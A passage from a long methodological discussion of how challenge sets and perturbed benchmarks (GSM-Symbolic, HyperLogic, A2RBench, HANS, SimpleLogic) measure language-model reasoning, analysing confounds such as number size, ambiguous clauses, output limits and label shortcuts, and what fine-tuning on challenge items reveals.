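Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection, writing that their number ranges were close to GSM8K's and showing that two of the larger open models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But Długosz and colleagues checked the whole set and found a clear shift towards larger numbers. They scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The original toy problem scores log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 = 5.1, while a variant with 60, 50 and 40 toys and a total of 300 scores 7.6.

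With this measure included, being a variant no longer had a significant effect for four of the eight affected models. Arithmetic could therefore account for a good part of the effect, though this doesn't prove that the remaining effect is zero. When the models wrote a short Python program and left the calculation to the computer, the link between large numbers and errors disappeared.

The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop persisted when the wording of the prompt changed but vanished when the model could write code, which suggests that its weakness was arithmetic. Llama 3 8B returned many empty answers when the worked examples in the prompt used an unfamiliar layout, so part of its trouble was with the format. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a small mathematics model, were the only two for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns copied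 from training data. These diagnoses come from comparing results across prompts, and nobody has confirmed them by looking inside the models.

### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

The drops on GSM-NoOp are too large for any of this to explain. Ivanova and colleagues found them significant for every model. How to interpret them depends on whether a sensible reader would consider the added clauses irrelevant.

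Some of the answers marked wrong are clearly mistakes. In one item, Liam buys school supplies, and the question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The stated prices are current, so he should pay $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Another item asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer leaves out the donation, but a person might reasonably suppose that the condition was meant to affect the answer.

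Mirzadeh and colleagues never released the NoOp items, so nobody can count how many are like the second example. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a replication from March 2026, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses meant to be irrelevant, in the style of the published examples, which gave 945 usable items. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to check whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 items (12%) passed. One clause that passed was "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls", in a question about counting children. One that failed was a note that three of a basketball player's shots had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the score.

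On the full set, the models lost about as much accuracy as in 2024. On the accepted items, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the version tested was current in 2024. It lost a lot on the full set and almost nothing on the accepted items, so improvements in models since 2024 can't explain the difference.

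The audit also has weaknesses. With 117 items and an accuracy near 95%, the standard error is about 2 points, so the replication could miss a small drop, though not one of 30 points. Claude Opus 4.6, which also audited the clauses, accepted 36% and agreed only modestly with GPT-5.5. If a clause misleads GPT-5.5 in the same way as other models, GPT-5.5 may label it ambiguous and so discard the very items that other models get wrong. Human readers would be better judges. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the original NoOp scores as a measure of reasoning until somebody can inspect the items.

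Faulty items can also change scores substantially on other benchmarks. Nwadike and colleagues point out that correcting ambiguous questions and wrong labels has changed both models' accuracy and their rankings. An audit of FOLIO, a benchmark of logic problems written by people, found errors in 42.5% of the formal translations behind its answers, and correcting the labels changed models' accuracy by 11 to 23 points.

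### HyperLogic: variants that are meant to be harder

That audit partly motivated HyperLogic-Base, a newer set introduced in *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026). It began as 228 logic problems in Chinese that undergraduates had written. AI agents then made them harder by adding branches, distracting information, hypothetical changes and extra questions. The resulting set has 195 items with an average of 4.7 sub-questions each. The rewriting uses no template and is not meant to preserve the difficulty of the originals.

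Two other agents separately translated each finished item into a formal model, and a logic solver computed the answers from each translation. A human expert, with help from an AI agent, resolved disagreements and looked for misreadings that both translations shared.

Seven models scored between 83.9% and 89.8% on the original problems and between 44.6% and 77.6% on the rewritten ones. But a rewritten item counts as correct only if the model gets all its sub-questions right, while each original has only one question. The last column of the table gives the percentage of sub-questions each model got right.

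| Model | Original problems | Whole rewritten items | Individual sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.8 | 77.6 | 92.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5 | 74.2 | 88.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.6 | 57.9 | 81.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 87.0 | 52.5 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.9 | 51.8 | 81.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.3 | 45.6 | 67.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 85.8 | 44.6 | 73.2 |

When sub-questions are scored individually, the two best models did slightly better on the rewritten problems than on the originals. An average item has 4.7 sub-questions, so a model that gets 92.6% of sub-questions right and makes errors at random would get every part of an item right about 0.926^4.7 = 70% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol got every part right on 77.6% of items, and 70% of the items it failed had a single wrong sub-question. Its apparent loss of 12 points could therefore come entirely from the stricter scoring. The comparison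 isn't perfect, since some of the new sub-questions may be easier than the questions the students wrote.

The other five models lost 2.7 to 20.1 points of accuracy on individual questions. GLM-5.3 lost the most, but it also reached its output limit without giving a usable answer in 99 of its 585 runs, or 17%. Its accuracy in the remaining runs was about 67.2/0.83 = 81%, similar to Kimi K3's or DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The runs that hit the limit were probably on harder questions, so 81% likely overstates what its accuracy would be across all questions. Even so, a large part of GLM-5.3's drop may come from overlong outputs.

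The answer key may also favour the two highest-scoring models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, because they made the two formal translations of every item. If a sentence has two defensible readings, the key may use the one these models tend to give. The expert's review should reduce this risk, but it can't remove it completely.

*HyperLogic* found that between 50% and 64% of each model's errors came from listing too few or too many possible cases, and most models missed valid cases much more often than they added invalid ones. Misreading a rule accounted for 12% to 26% of errors. On a separate set of 100 much larger problems, no model got more than 16% right by answering directly, but all seven improved by at least 16 points when they could write and run code. This pattern fits trouble keeping track of many possibilities better than a failure to follow the logic.

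### A2RBench: the same puzzle in different symbols

Changing the symbols in a puzzle while keeping its structure looks like a cleaner test, because it doesn't make the arithmetic harder or add clauses. *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which a model sees a few inputs and their outputs, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new input. A rule might interleave the two halves of a sequence or shift the rows of a grid. In the remapped version, a program replaces every symbol with another, for example 0 with "a" and 1 with "b".

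GPT-5 fell 17.7 points, from 41.3% on the original puzzles to 23.6% on the remapped ones, and GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, two smaller OpenAI models, fell by about as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 34.2% to 32.5%, and the newer GPT-5.2 from 32.5% to 28.5%. Ma and colleagues take the large drops as evidence that a model relies on familiar symbols instead of abstract structure.

This is better evidence than most, since the logical problem stays the same and some models are hardly affected by the change. But the remapped items come from only 36 rules, so the 351 pairs amount to far fewer than 351 independent comparisons. It's also unclear whether people find the remapped puzzles as easy as the originals. The human volunteers solved both versions of those 36 rules, but the published results don't report the two versions separately.

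The human comparison depends on which people were tested. The headline figures, on 108 tasks, are 68.5% for five computer science PhD participants and 39.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Five computer science undergraduates scored 48.3%, and five undergraduates from other subjects scored 25.2%, well below the model.

Some of the puzzles may not have a single right answer. A language model wrote each rule as a program, along with a second program that undoes it, and Ma and colleagues kept only rules for which the second program recovers the original input. This guarantees that different inputs give different outputs, but not that the solution is unique, as they argue, because the solver sees only the examples and more than one reversible rule can fit them. Suppose the examples turn [1, 2] into [2, 1] and [3, 4] into [4, 3]. The rule could be "reverse the list" or "swap each neighbouring pair",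 and both are reversible. For [1, 2, 3, 4], the first gives [4, 3, 2, 1] and the second gives [2, 1, 4, 3]. The only other check that could exclude such puzzles from the final set is another language model's judgement.

Other variants in the set change the difficulty, sometimes by making a puzzle easier. The program expanded 72 rules into 703 puzzles by supplying new inputs, including edge cases such as empty grids. Average accuracy rose to 54.8% on the first batch of edge cases, nearly three times the usual level, probably because many of these inputs were nearly empty and therefore easy. Ma and colleagues call the result a paradox because these inputs scored highest on their measure of complexity, compressed size divided by original size. But the average ratio was 4.3, so compression made the inputs more than four times larger. This happens with very short inputs because a compressed file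 has a fixed-length header.

A model can also score low on the set because it fails to produce a proper answer. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 0%, and an AI analyst classed all of its responses as collapses, a separate category from finding the wrong rule or applying the right one badly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 13.1%, with a collapse rate of 84.7%. Neither score is strong evidence about whether the model can infer rules.

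### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute about generated puzzles centred on output limits. In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, several of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used four puzzles, whose size a program can increase step by step, to test models that reason at length before answering. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero.

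Two further observations seemed to rule out an innocent explanation for the collapse. Near the point of collapse, the models began to reason for less time, although they had plenty of output allowance left. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out, they still collapsed at about the same problem size.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for *N* disks takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move, so the largest puzzles needed more text than the models could produce. Some of the River Crossing puzzles also had no solution. In these, pairs of people must cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom, and a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across. The test had marked models wrong for failing to solve these puzzles.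 Lawsen also reported that models could easily write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

The point about unsolvable puzzles is correct. The point about length explains less of the drop in accuracy than it seems to. If each move takes eight tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the limit is 64,000 tokens, a solution for 12 disks, with 4,095 moves, fits easily, while one for 13 disks, with 8,191 moves, is slightly too long. But accuracy had already fallen to about zero at ten disks, where the 1,023 moves would take only about 8,000 tokens.

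Small slips could explain that earlier collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes 1,023 moves without an error in about 36% of attempts (0.999^1023). At 99.5% per move, it succeeds in only 0.6%. We would therefore expect a steep fall to zero from a model that knows the method but occasionally makes a mistake. The program Lawsen asked for avoids those slips, but it is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it may require little more than recall.

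Shojaee and colleagues' best evidence came from comparing two puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. The River Crossing puzzle has a shorter solution, so neither length nor impossibility explains the failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few River Crossing puzzles of that size in training. If so, it failed because the puzzle was unfamiliar.

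In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) side mostly with the critics. They argue that failures on very large puzzles are hard to separate from limits on output, and that a puzzle with a fixed repeating solution tests bookkeeping more than reasoning. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, excludes such puzzles and requires logical proofs that fit within a few pages. Bookkeeping matters when a model has to carry out a thousand steps correctly, but judging by its title, the 2025 paper was meant to measure something else.

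### What low and high scores predict

Schlegel and colleagues, following Gardner and colleagues, hold that challenge sets have "only negative predictive power", meaning that a low score shows that a model lacks the skill, but a high score doesn't show that it has it. The claim about low scores needs closer examination, but the claim about high scores follows from the earlier discussion of shortcuts. A model trained on a public generator's output has a further way to score well without the skill.

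The claim that a model lacks a skill is useful when it is about reliability, meaning the probability that the model gets a valid item right. If having a skill meant getting every valid item right, one wrong answer to a valid item would disprove it, and no number of right answers could prove it. By that standard hardly anyone can do arithmetic, because people make mistakes too.

Let *a* be the chance that a model without the skill gets a low score, and *b* the chance that a model with the skill gets a low score anyway. If both kinds of model are equally common before the test, then

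P(no skill | low score) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

P(skill | high score) = (1 − *b*) / [(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)]

Suppose that half of the unskilled models pass by using shortcuts, so *a* = 0.5, and that skilled models rarely fail, so *b* = 0.05. A low score then makes it 91% likely that the model lacks the skill, while a high score makes it only 66% likely that the model has it. Schlegel and colleagues describe this asymmetry.

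Now suppose that larger numbers, ambiguous clauses and output limits cause 40% of skilled models to score low (*b* = 0.4). A low score then makes a missing skill only 56% likely, and a high score makes the skill 55% likely, so either result is very weak evidence. If shortcuts and accidental obstacles are both rare, with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.05, both probabilities are 95% and the asymmetry disappears. The asymmetry therefore depends on how the particular challenge set was built.

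A drop is more informative when its pattern matches a specific prediction. Nearly all of BERT's errors on HANS went in the direction expected if it used the suspected heuristics, which general difficulty would not produce. When GPT-5's score fell after a change of symbols, the main thing that had changed was its familiarity with the symbols, so that drop is also informative, though less so. A lower average is harder to interpret when the items are also longer, are scored more strictly and use bigger numbers, because too many explanations fit.

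*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) separates fundamental failures, which affect many tasks, from weaknesses in a particular domain and from inconsistent performance under minor changes. A well-controlled drop on variants is direct evidence of inconsistent performance. To show a fundamental inability, a researcher would need to find similar failures across many tasks and explain what the same models do well.

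The three models that Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested scored between 97% and 100% on three older sets of logic puzzles, TruthQuest, SATBench and ZebraLogic. As of late 2026, AI systems have also settled open problems in mathematics with proofs that a computer can check. Nobody can produce such a proof by matching an old problem to a stored answer, so the claim that AI systems can't reason at all is no longer tenable.

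Such achievements don't cancel the failures, because the two kinds of task test different things. A search for a proof can discard any number of failed attempts, as long as a checker can recognise one that works. On a challenge set, a model usually gets one attempt at each item, and accuracy is the share of items it gets right. A system can therefore solve a famous open problem and still be unreliable on a certain kind of simple question.

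Arkoudas and Batzoglou found this sort of unevenness within single models. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22% of a set of very hard competition problems on which teams of human mathematicians averaged about 19%, yet it consistently ranked in the bottom half of 24 models on ProofGrid. Models also often wrote a faulty step in a proof, then correctly rejected the same step when they saw it on its own. They had the knowledge to avoid the error but didn't apply it reliably while writing a long proof.

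## Fine-tuning on a challenge set to find out why a model failed it

A model can fail a challenge set because its training data gave it no reason to learn the skill, or because models of its kind can't learn the skill at all. If the data are to blame, a few suitable examples should fix the problem. If the model is to blame, they shouldn't help much. Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a test and called it inoculation, since the model gets a small dose of whatever defeated it. (The technique described in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) shares the word but has a different purpose, which is to stop a model from picking up unwanted traits during fine-tuning.)

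The test is harder to interpret than it looks, because a model can also recover by learning the challenge set's labelling rule.

### The procedure and its three outcomes

Inoculation needs an original dataset and a challenge set, each with a training part and a test part. The challenge set's training part can be small.

1. Train the model on the original dataset.
2. Test it on both test parts. The difference between the two scores is the performance gap.
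3. Continue training on a few challenge items. Liu and colleagues repeated this step with different numbers of items, up to 1,000. They stopped each run once accuracy on some held-back original items had not improved for five passes through the data.
4. Test the model on both test parts again.

| Result | What Liu and colleagues took it to mean |
|---|---|
| The gap closes and the original score stays high | The original training data lacked variety, and the model can handle the challenge |
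| Neither score changes much | The model has a fundamental weakness |
| The original score falls, whatever happens to the challenge score | The two datasets conflict, for example because they have different mixes of labels or because a cue works in only one of them |

Results can also fall between these three. Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model, and reported the one with the best challenge score, so their recoveries are best cases.

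### Six challenge sets

Five of the sets are "stress tests" for natural language inference that Naik and colleagues published in 2018. Liu and colleagues tested ESIM and Decomposable Attention, both trained on MultiNLI, on these five. The sixth set, Adversarial SQuAD, tests reading comprehension, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. They tested two other pre-BERT models on it, BiDAF and QANet.

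| Challenge set | What its makers did | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Added "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 100 items closed over 90% of ESIM's gap, and its original score held |
| Negation | Added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | The same |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | Added "and true is true" to the premise five times | Little change in either score |
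| Numerical reasoning | Wrote pairs of sentences about quantities | 100 items closed ESIM's whole gap and 750 closed Decomposable Attention's, but their original scores fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Added a misleading sentence to the end of the passage | 400 items closed over 60% of BiDAF's gap, but its original score fell by 7% |

A hundred items is less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training set, so Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that models failed the word overlap and negation sets because of a gap in the training data that is easy to fill. But the models may not have learned anything about negation. Every item in the negation set ends with the same five words, so a model can do well by learning to ignore them.

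The two sets on which inoculation failed are weak evidence of a fundamental flaw. On length mismatch, ESIM's gap was only 2.5 points before fine-tuning, so there was little to close. The spelling result is more informative, because a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter showed a similar trend. Still, a model can learn to ignore one fixed phrase from a few examples, but misspellings come in thousands of forms, so a thousand items may have been too few.

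### Three rules that look like arithmetic

One item in the numerical reasoning set pairs the premise that Tim has 350 pounds of cement with the hypothesis that he has less than 750 pounds. Naik and colleagues had concluded from the original failures that the model they tested couldn't reason about numbers. But ESIM caught up after fine-tuning on 100 examples, which is very few for learning arithmetic.

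Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation. The set has 7,596 items, divided equally among the three labels, and three rules applied in order label 82% of them correctly.

| Rule | Items covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 |
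| If only the premise contains either phrase, answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| All three | 7,596 | 6,233 |

The middle rule is the most useful, covering 35% of the items, 95% of which are neutral. None of the rules compares two numbers, and they get the item about Tim wrong. His 350 pounds are certainly less than 750, but the hypothesis contains "less than", so the rules label the item "neutral".

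A model that learned only these three rules would score 82% on the challenge set. That is higher than the MultiNLI scores of ESIM (77%) and Decomposable Attention (72%) in McCoy and colleagues' tests, so the model would appear to have recovered completely.

The rules could also explain why the original scores fell. Most MultiNLI pairs contain neither phrase, so a model that applied the first rule to them would answer "contradiction" nearly every time. Even a partial shift toward that answer would lower accuracy.

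Liu and colleagues didn't check which rules the models had learned, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Scoring the inoculated model separately on the 1,363 items that the rules get wrong would test it directly. The model's accuracy on those items should be close to zero if it follows the rules, and about the same as on the rest if it compares the numbers.

Inoculation is even less informative when one label dominates. Naik and colleagues' antonym set contains only contradictions, so a model can get a perfect score by always answering "contradiction". Liu and colleagues left it out of their main analysis for this reason.

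### Moving the misleading sentence

Adversarial SQuAD has a similar weakness, because the misleading sentence always comes at the end of the passage. Jia and Liang, who created the dataset, had already shown that models trained on such items learn to ignore the last sentence. Liu and colleagues suspected that their inoculated models had done the same.

*Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (Chen and Tanrikulu, 2024) tested this by shuffling the sentences in each passage. The study used a small ELECTRA model, a relative of BERT, and measured F1, a score that gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the right one. After inoculation with 700 items, the model's F1 rose from 71.0 to 81.3 on the normal challenge set and from 69.1 to 73.9 on the shuffled one. So about half of the 10-point gain remained when position was no longer a reliable cue.

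The model therefore seems to have learned more than to ignore the last sentence. But Chen and Tanrikulu don't mention removing the 700 inoculation items from the tests, so both gains may be inflated. The choice of items also mattered. When they picked the 500 items on which the model's score had varied most during a trial training run, the model reached 83.4 on the normal set and 76.0 on the shuffled one.

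### Changing one thing between training and test

Shuffling the passages is a transfer test. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) made such tests a regular part of inoculation. They argued that a model can recover by learning the quirks of one dataset, so they varied one feature at a time between the training and test items. They tested BERT, already fine-tuned on MultiNLI, on comparing numbers and recognising two ways of describing a transfer.

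The number items came from real MultiNLI sentences that were turned into templates. Paid workers supplied new words for the slots, and a program varied the numbers and the phrases before them. For example, the premise that a marriage lasted more than 7 years entails that it lasted more than 2 years, contradicts the claim that it lasted less than 5, and leaves open whether it lasted 8.

BERT initially got 40% of these items right, and only 2% of the neutral ones. When the training and test items came from different templates, it seemed to learn the skill after about 10,000 training items and was nearly perfect after 100,000. Its MultiNLI accuracy fell by up to 6.5%. Rozen and colleagues note that, under the original method, this improvement on the challenge items would indicate a gap in MultiNLI rather than a weakness in BERT.

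They then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new items in that range, but its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299 was still below 70% after 20,000 training items and had levelled off. Accuracy on numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 was about the same as on numbers from 200 to 299.

Even a score near 70% doesn't require much skill at comparing numbers. The premise and the hypothesis can each use "more than", "less than" or neither, and each of the nine combinations rules out one of the three labels. For example, if the premise gives an exact number, the hypothesis is either true or false, so "neutral" is impossible. If both sentences say "more than", they can't contradict each other. A model that used the phrases to eliminate one label and guessed between the other two would get at least half the items right on average.

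Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT mostly memorised particular pairs of numbers, and a rough count makes this believable. The range from 30 to 49 contains 20 numbers, so there are 400 ordered pairs. With nine combinations of phrases, there are 3,600 distinct cases, so 20,000 training items would cover each case more than five times on average.

They conclude that BERT has an inherent weakness in learning to compare numbers. The experiment doesn't fully support this, since training on only twenty numbers might not teach a general rule to a capable model either. In the earlier experiment, the numbers ran from 2 to 999, which allows about a million ordered pairs. BERT can't have memorised most of those from 100,000 items, so BERT probably learned something more general, unless the generator kept reusing a small number of pairs. Testing that version of BERT on numbers above 999 would help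 settle the question.

The other skill, dative alternation, is knowing that "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him". To make a contradiction, the program removed the thing given, so that in one example allies who had promised to lend Italy some of their land instead promised to lend Italy. At first, BERT answered "entailment" to almost everything. After 4,000 training items, it got about 90% of the contradictions right, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell by about 2%.

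Here the learning transferred well to verbs that BERT had not seen during fine-tuning, but less well to complicated sentences. BERT did worse on long sentences with deeply nested verbs when it had trained on short, simple sentences than when it had trained on other long ones. For number comparison, differences in sentence complexity changed results by at most 3.2 points once BERT had seen 3,000 items.

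However, the good transfer to new verbs may partly reflect an easy cue. A reader could often spot the contradictory hypotheses without seeing the premise, because they describe implausible events, such as someone lending Italy.

So the kind of variety that training needs depends on the skill. The dative examples had to vary in sentence structure, and the number comparison examples had to vary in the numbers used. Varying only the wording of the number comparison examples would not have revealed the failure.

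### Retraining on HANS-like items

McCoy and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment. They generated 30,000 new items from HANS's 30 templates and added them to MultiNLI's training set, increasing its size by about 8%. They then retrained all four of their models on the combined set, whereas inoculation continues training a finished model.

BERT, which had averaged 55% on HANS, now scored 100% in all six categories, and its MultiNLI score was essentially unchanged. ESIM did almost as well. Decomposable Attention still got only 26% of the non-entailed word-overlap items right, and its MultiNLI score fell from 72% to 66%. This failure reflects a weakness in the model. It ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor", however many examples it gets.

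To test for transfer, McCoy and colleagues repeated the retraining five times, leaving out six templates each time, and tested each model on the six it had not seen. Averaging their published results gives this comparison for BERT:

| Training data | HANS entailment items | HANS non-entailment items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI only | 97% | 12% | 55% |
| With HANS-like items, tested on withheld templates | 73% | 56% | 64% |
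| With HANS-like items from all templates | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The retraining raised BERT's average by 45 points on templates it had seen, but by only 9 on templates it hadn't. Accuracy on the entailment items fell, so part of the improvement on withheld non-entailment items may come from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often.

Passive sentences show how this can happen. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails that the tourists supported the authors, and BERT got 100% of such items right before the retraining. When McCoy and colleagues left these items out of the retraining data, BERT got 0% of them right. The data still contained passive sentences paired with hypotheses that don't follow, so BERT had probably learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive. When they instead left out the passives with hypotheses that don't follow, BERT got 0% of those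 right, as it had before the retraining.

Other templates transferred well. Accuracy on subject-object swaps rose from 0% to 100%, even though the training set contained no swaps. But each of these results comes from one training run, and BERT's accuracy on swaps varies a lot between runs, so the results for single templates are less reliable than the averages.

The improvement also partly transferred to a set made by other researchers, which uses different words and a type of sentence that HANS lacks. Its items are comparisons, such as whether "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" entails the same sentence with the animals swapped. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed items rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. It still got all the entailed items right, so this gain can't come from answering "non-entailment" more often. McCoy and colleagues suspect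 that accuracy rose less on long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

### When the original score falls

In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa on an inference task where each premise is a table of facts. They edited hypotheses so that true statements became false and false ones became true. After fine-tuning on 100 edited items, accuracy on new items with flipped labels rose from 51% to 58%, but accuracy on the original test fell from 75% to 67%. They suggested that RoBERTa had been exploiting cues that work in the original data but not in the edited items.

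But the edited items were all entailments or contradictions, while a third of the original test items are neutral. On a sample of original items without the neutral ones, accuracy fell by less than a point, from 68.9% to 68.1%. If that sample is typical, accuracy on neutral items must have fallen by about 20 points to produce the overall drop. RoBERTa may have learned that "neutral" was no longer a likely answer. This can't fully explain the results of a second experiment with altered tables, where accuracy fell by about 6 points even on the original entailments and contradictions.

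In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of task with five challenge sets. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 500 items from one set at a time, or on a mixture with 500 from each, and then tested it on all five sets. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Fine-tuned on | Original test | Changed numbers | Changed places | Negation |
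|---|---|---|---|---|
| No challenge items | 72.7 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 46.9 |
| Changed numbers | 62.1 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 49.6 |
| Changed places | 55.8 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 53.9 |
| Negation | 66.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 71.9 |
| Mixture of all five sets | 72.6 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 66.1 |

Training on numbers raised RoBERTa's score on numbers from 67.2% to 85.4%, and training on place names raised it by almost as much, 17 points. Place names can't teach a model much about quantities. The two sets must share some other regularity, such as a similar mix of labels, and RoBERTa may have learned that instead. The gain from training on numbers would not have shown this on its own.

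The mixture improved all three challenge scores in the table and left the original score intact. Its size, five times as many items, isn't the main reason, because the original score was still 70.4% with only 100 items from each set, or 500 in total. So a fall in the original score may only mean that the model trained on too narrow a set of items. Repeating the experiment with a mixture is one way to check.

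### Brief exposure and larger models

The results for larger models are mixed. In the same experiments, Gupta and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a mixture of challenge items helped GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B but not a smaller Flan-T5 model. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on difficult questions raised its accuracy by 3 points overall. One type of question improved by 24 points, another got 5 points worse, and most of the rest barely changed. An average gain can therefore hide very different results for different types of question.

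The recent method most similar to inoculation is train-before-test, which gives every model some training on a task before comparing them. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a version that needs only one labelled example. It first trains the model on that example with reinforcement learning. The model then answers each benchmark question many times, and training rewards whichever answer it gives most often, so this stage doesn't use the answer key.

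They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In previously published scores, the fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. Once all the models had been trained on practice examples, the gap almost vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers and kept its lead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. Their evidence is consistent with this, but practice could also have taught the base model some of the same skills. Models scored about as well on a held-out half of the questions as on the half they had practised on, which rules out simple memorisation. But both halves came from the same benchmark, so this is closer to a same-generator test than to a transfer test. It is safer to conclude that a 27-point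 lead is poor evidence of better reasoning if a little practice can erase it.

Their results also show that a single inoculation run with one set of items can give a misleading diagnosis, because the outcome depends on the training examples. When they instead fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 worked solutions, its score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection the solutions came from. On a medical benchmark, another small model trained without the single labelled example learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time.

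### What each pattern of results justifies

| Result of fine-tuning on challenge items | Reasonable conclusion | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The score recovers on a same-generator test, and there is no transfer test | The model can learn to answer this generator's items, by the skill or by a shortcut | Test with new templates, number ranges and sentence structures, and see how well a few simple rules score |
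| The score recovers on both same-generator and transfer tests, and the original score holds | The original data probably lacked suitable examples, and the model can learn the skill at least as widely as the transfer tests reach | Test further from the training items |
| The score recovers on a same-generator test but not on a transfer test | The model learned a shortcut or a narrow version of the skill | Train on more varied items before blaming the model |
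| Neither score changes much | This amount and kind of training didn't help, and a model weakness is possible | Make sure the gap was large enough to measure, then try more items, other learning rates and another type of model |
| The challenge score rises and the original score falls | The new items pulled the model away from the original task | Compare the mix of labels, look for simple rules, and repeat with a mixture that includes original items |
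| Training on an unrelated challenge set helps just as much | The gain probably doesn't come from the intended skill | Look for a regularity that the two sets share |
| Withheld items get worse when similar-looking training items have the opposite label | The model is using the form of the sentence to predict the label | Include both labels for each form, and withhold other templates for testing |

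## How correct labels can be predicted without the reasoning

Fine-tuned models may have picked up shortcuts from challenge sets, mostly from wording such as "less than" in a hypothesis or the same five words at the end of every item. A careful programmer can remove these cues. SimpleLogic, a set of deduction puzzles that Zhang and colleagues built in 2022, has almost no wording to exploit, and all its labels are correct. BERT still learned to predict the labels without learning the deduction, and the puzzles are simple enough to show how that can happen.

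### The puzzles

A SimpleLogic item has facts, rules, a query and a label. The facts list adjectives that describe Alice. Each rule has one to three conditions and a conclusion, as in "If lonely and hypocritical, then perfect". The query is another adjective, and the label is True if the facts and rules prove that it describes her and False if they don't. An item uses 5 to 30 adjectives and at most four times as many rules. The rules don't depend on what the adjectives mean, so knowing English doesn't help.

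Forward chaining solves any such item. It starts from the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all known, and repeats until nothing new appears. One published item has ten adjectives, 36 rules and a single fact, that Alice is frail. Four of the rules are enough to derive everything that follows:

- If frail, then helpless.
- If frail, then broad-minded.
- If helpless, then impatient.
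- If impatient, then long.

The first round adds "helpless" and "broad-minded", the second adds "impatient", and the third adds "long". Then the process stops. Every rule that concludes one of the remaining adjectives ("blushing", "disgusted", "fancy", "frantic" and "gifted") also has one of them as a condition, so none of these rules can ever apply. The query is whether Alice is disgusted, so the label is False.

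If the query had been "long", the label would have been True and the reasoning depth 3, because the shortest proof takes three steps. For a False query, the depth is roughly how far back a search must go before every possible proof has failed. Depths in SimpleLogic range from 0 to 6.

### BERT is big enough

A network of BERT's size and structure can do forward chaining, so those limits don't explain its failures on these puzzles. Zhang and colleagues showed this by choosing the weights themselves instead of training them. They proved that a BERT with *n* layers can solve every SimpleLogic item of depth *n* − 2 or less. The standard version has 12 layers, enough for depth 10, and their hand-built model got 100% of the items right.

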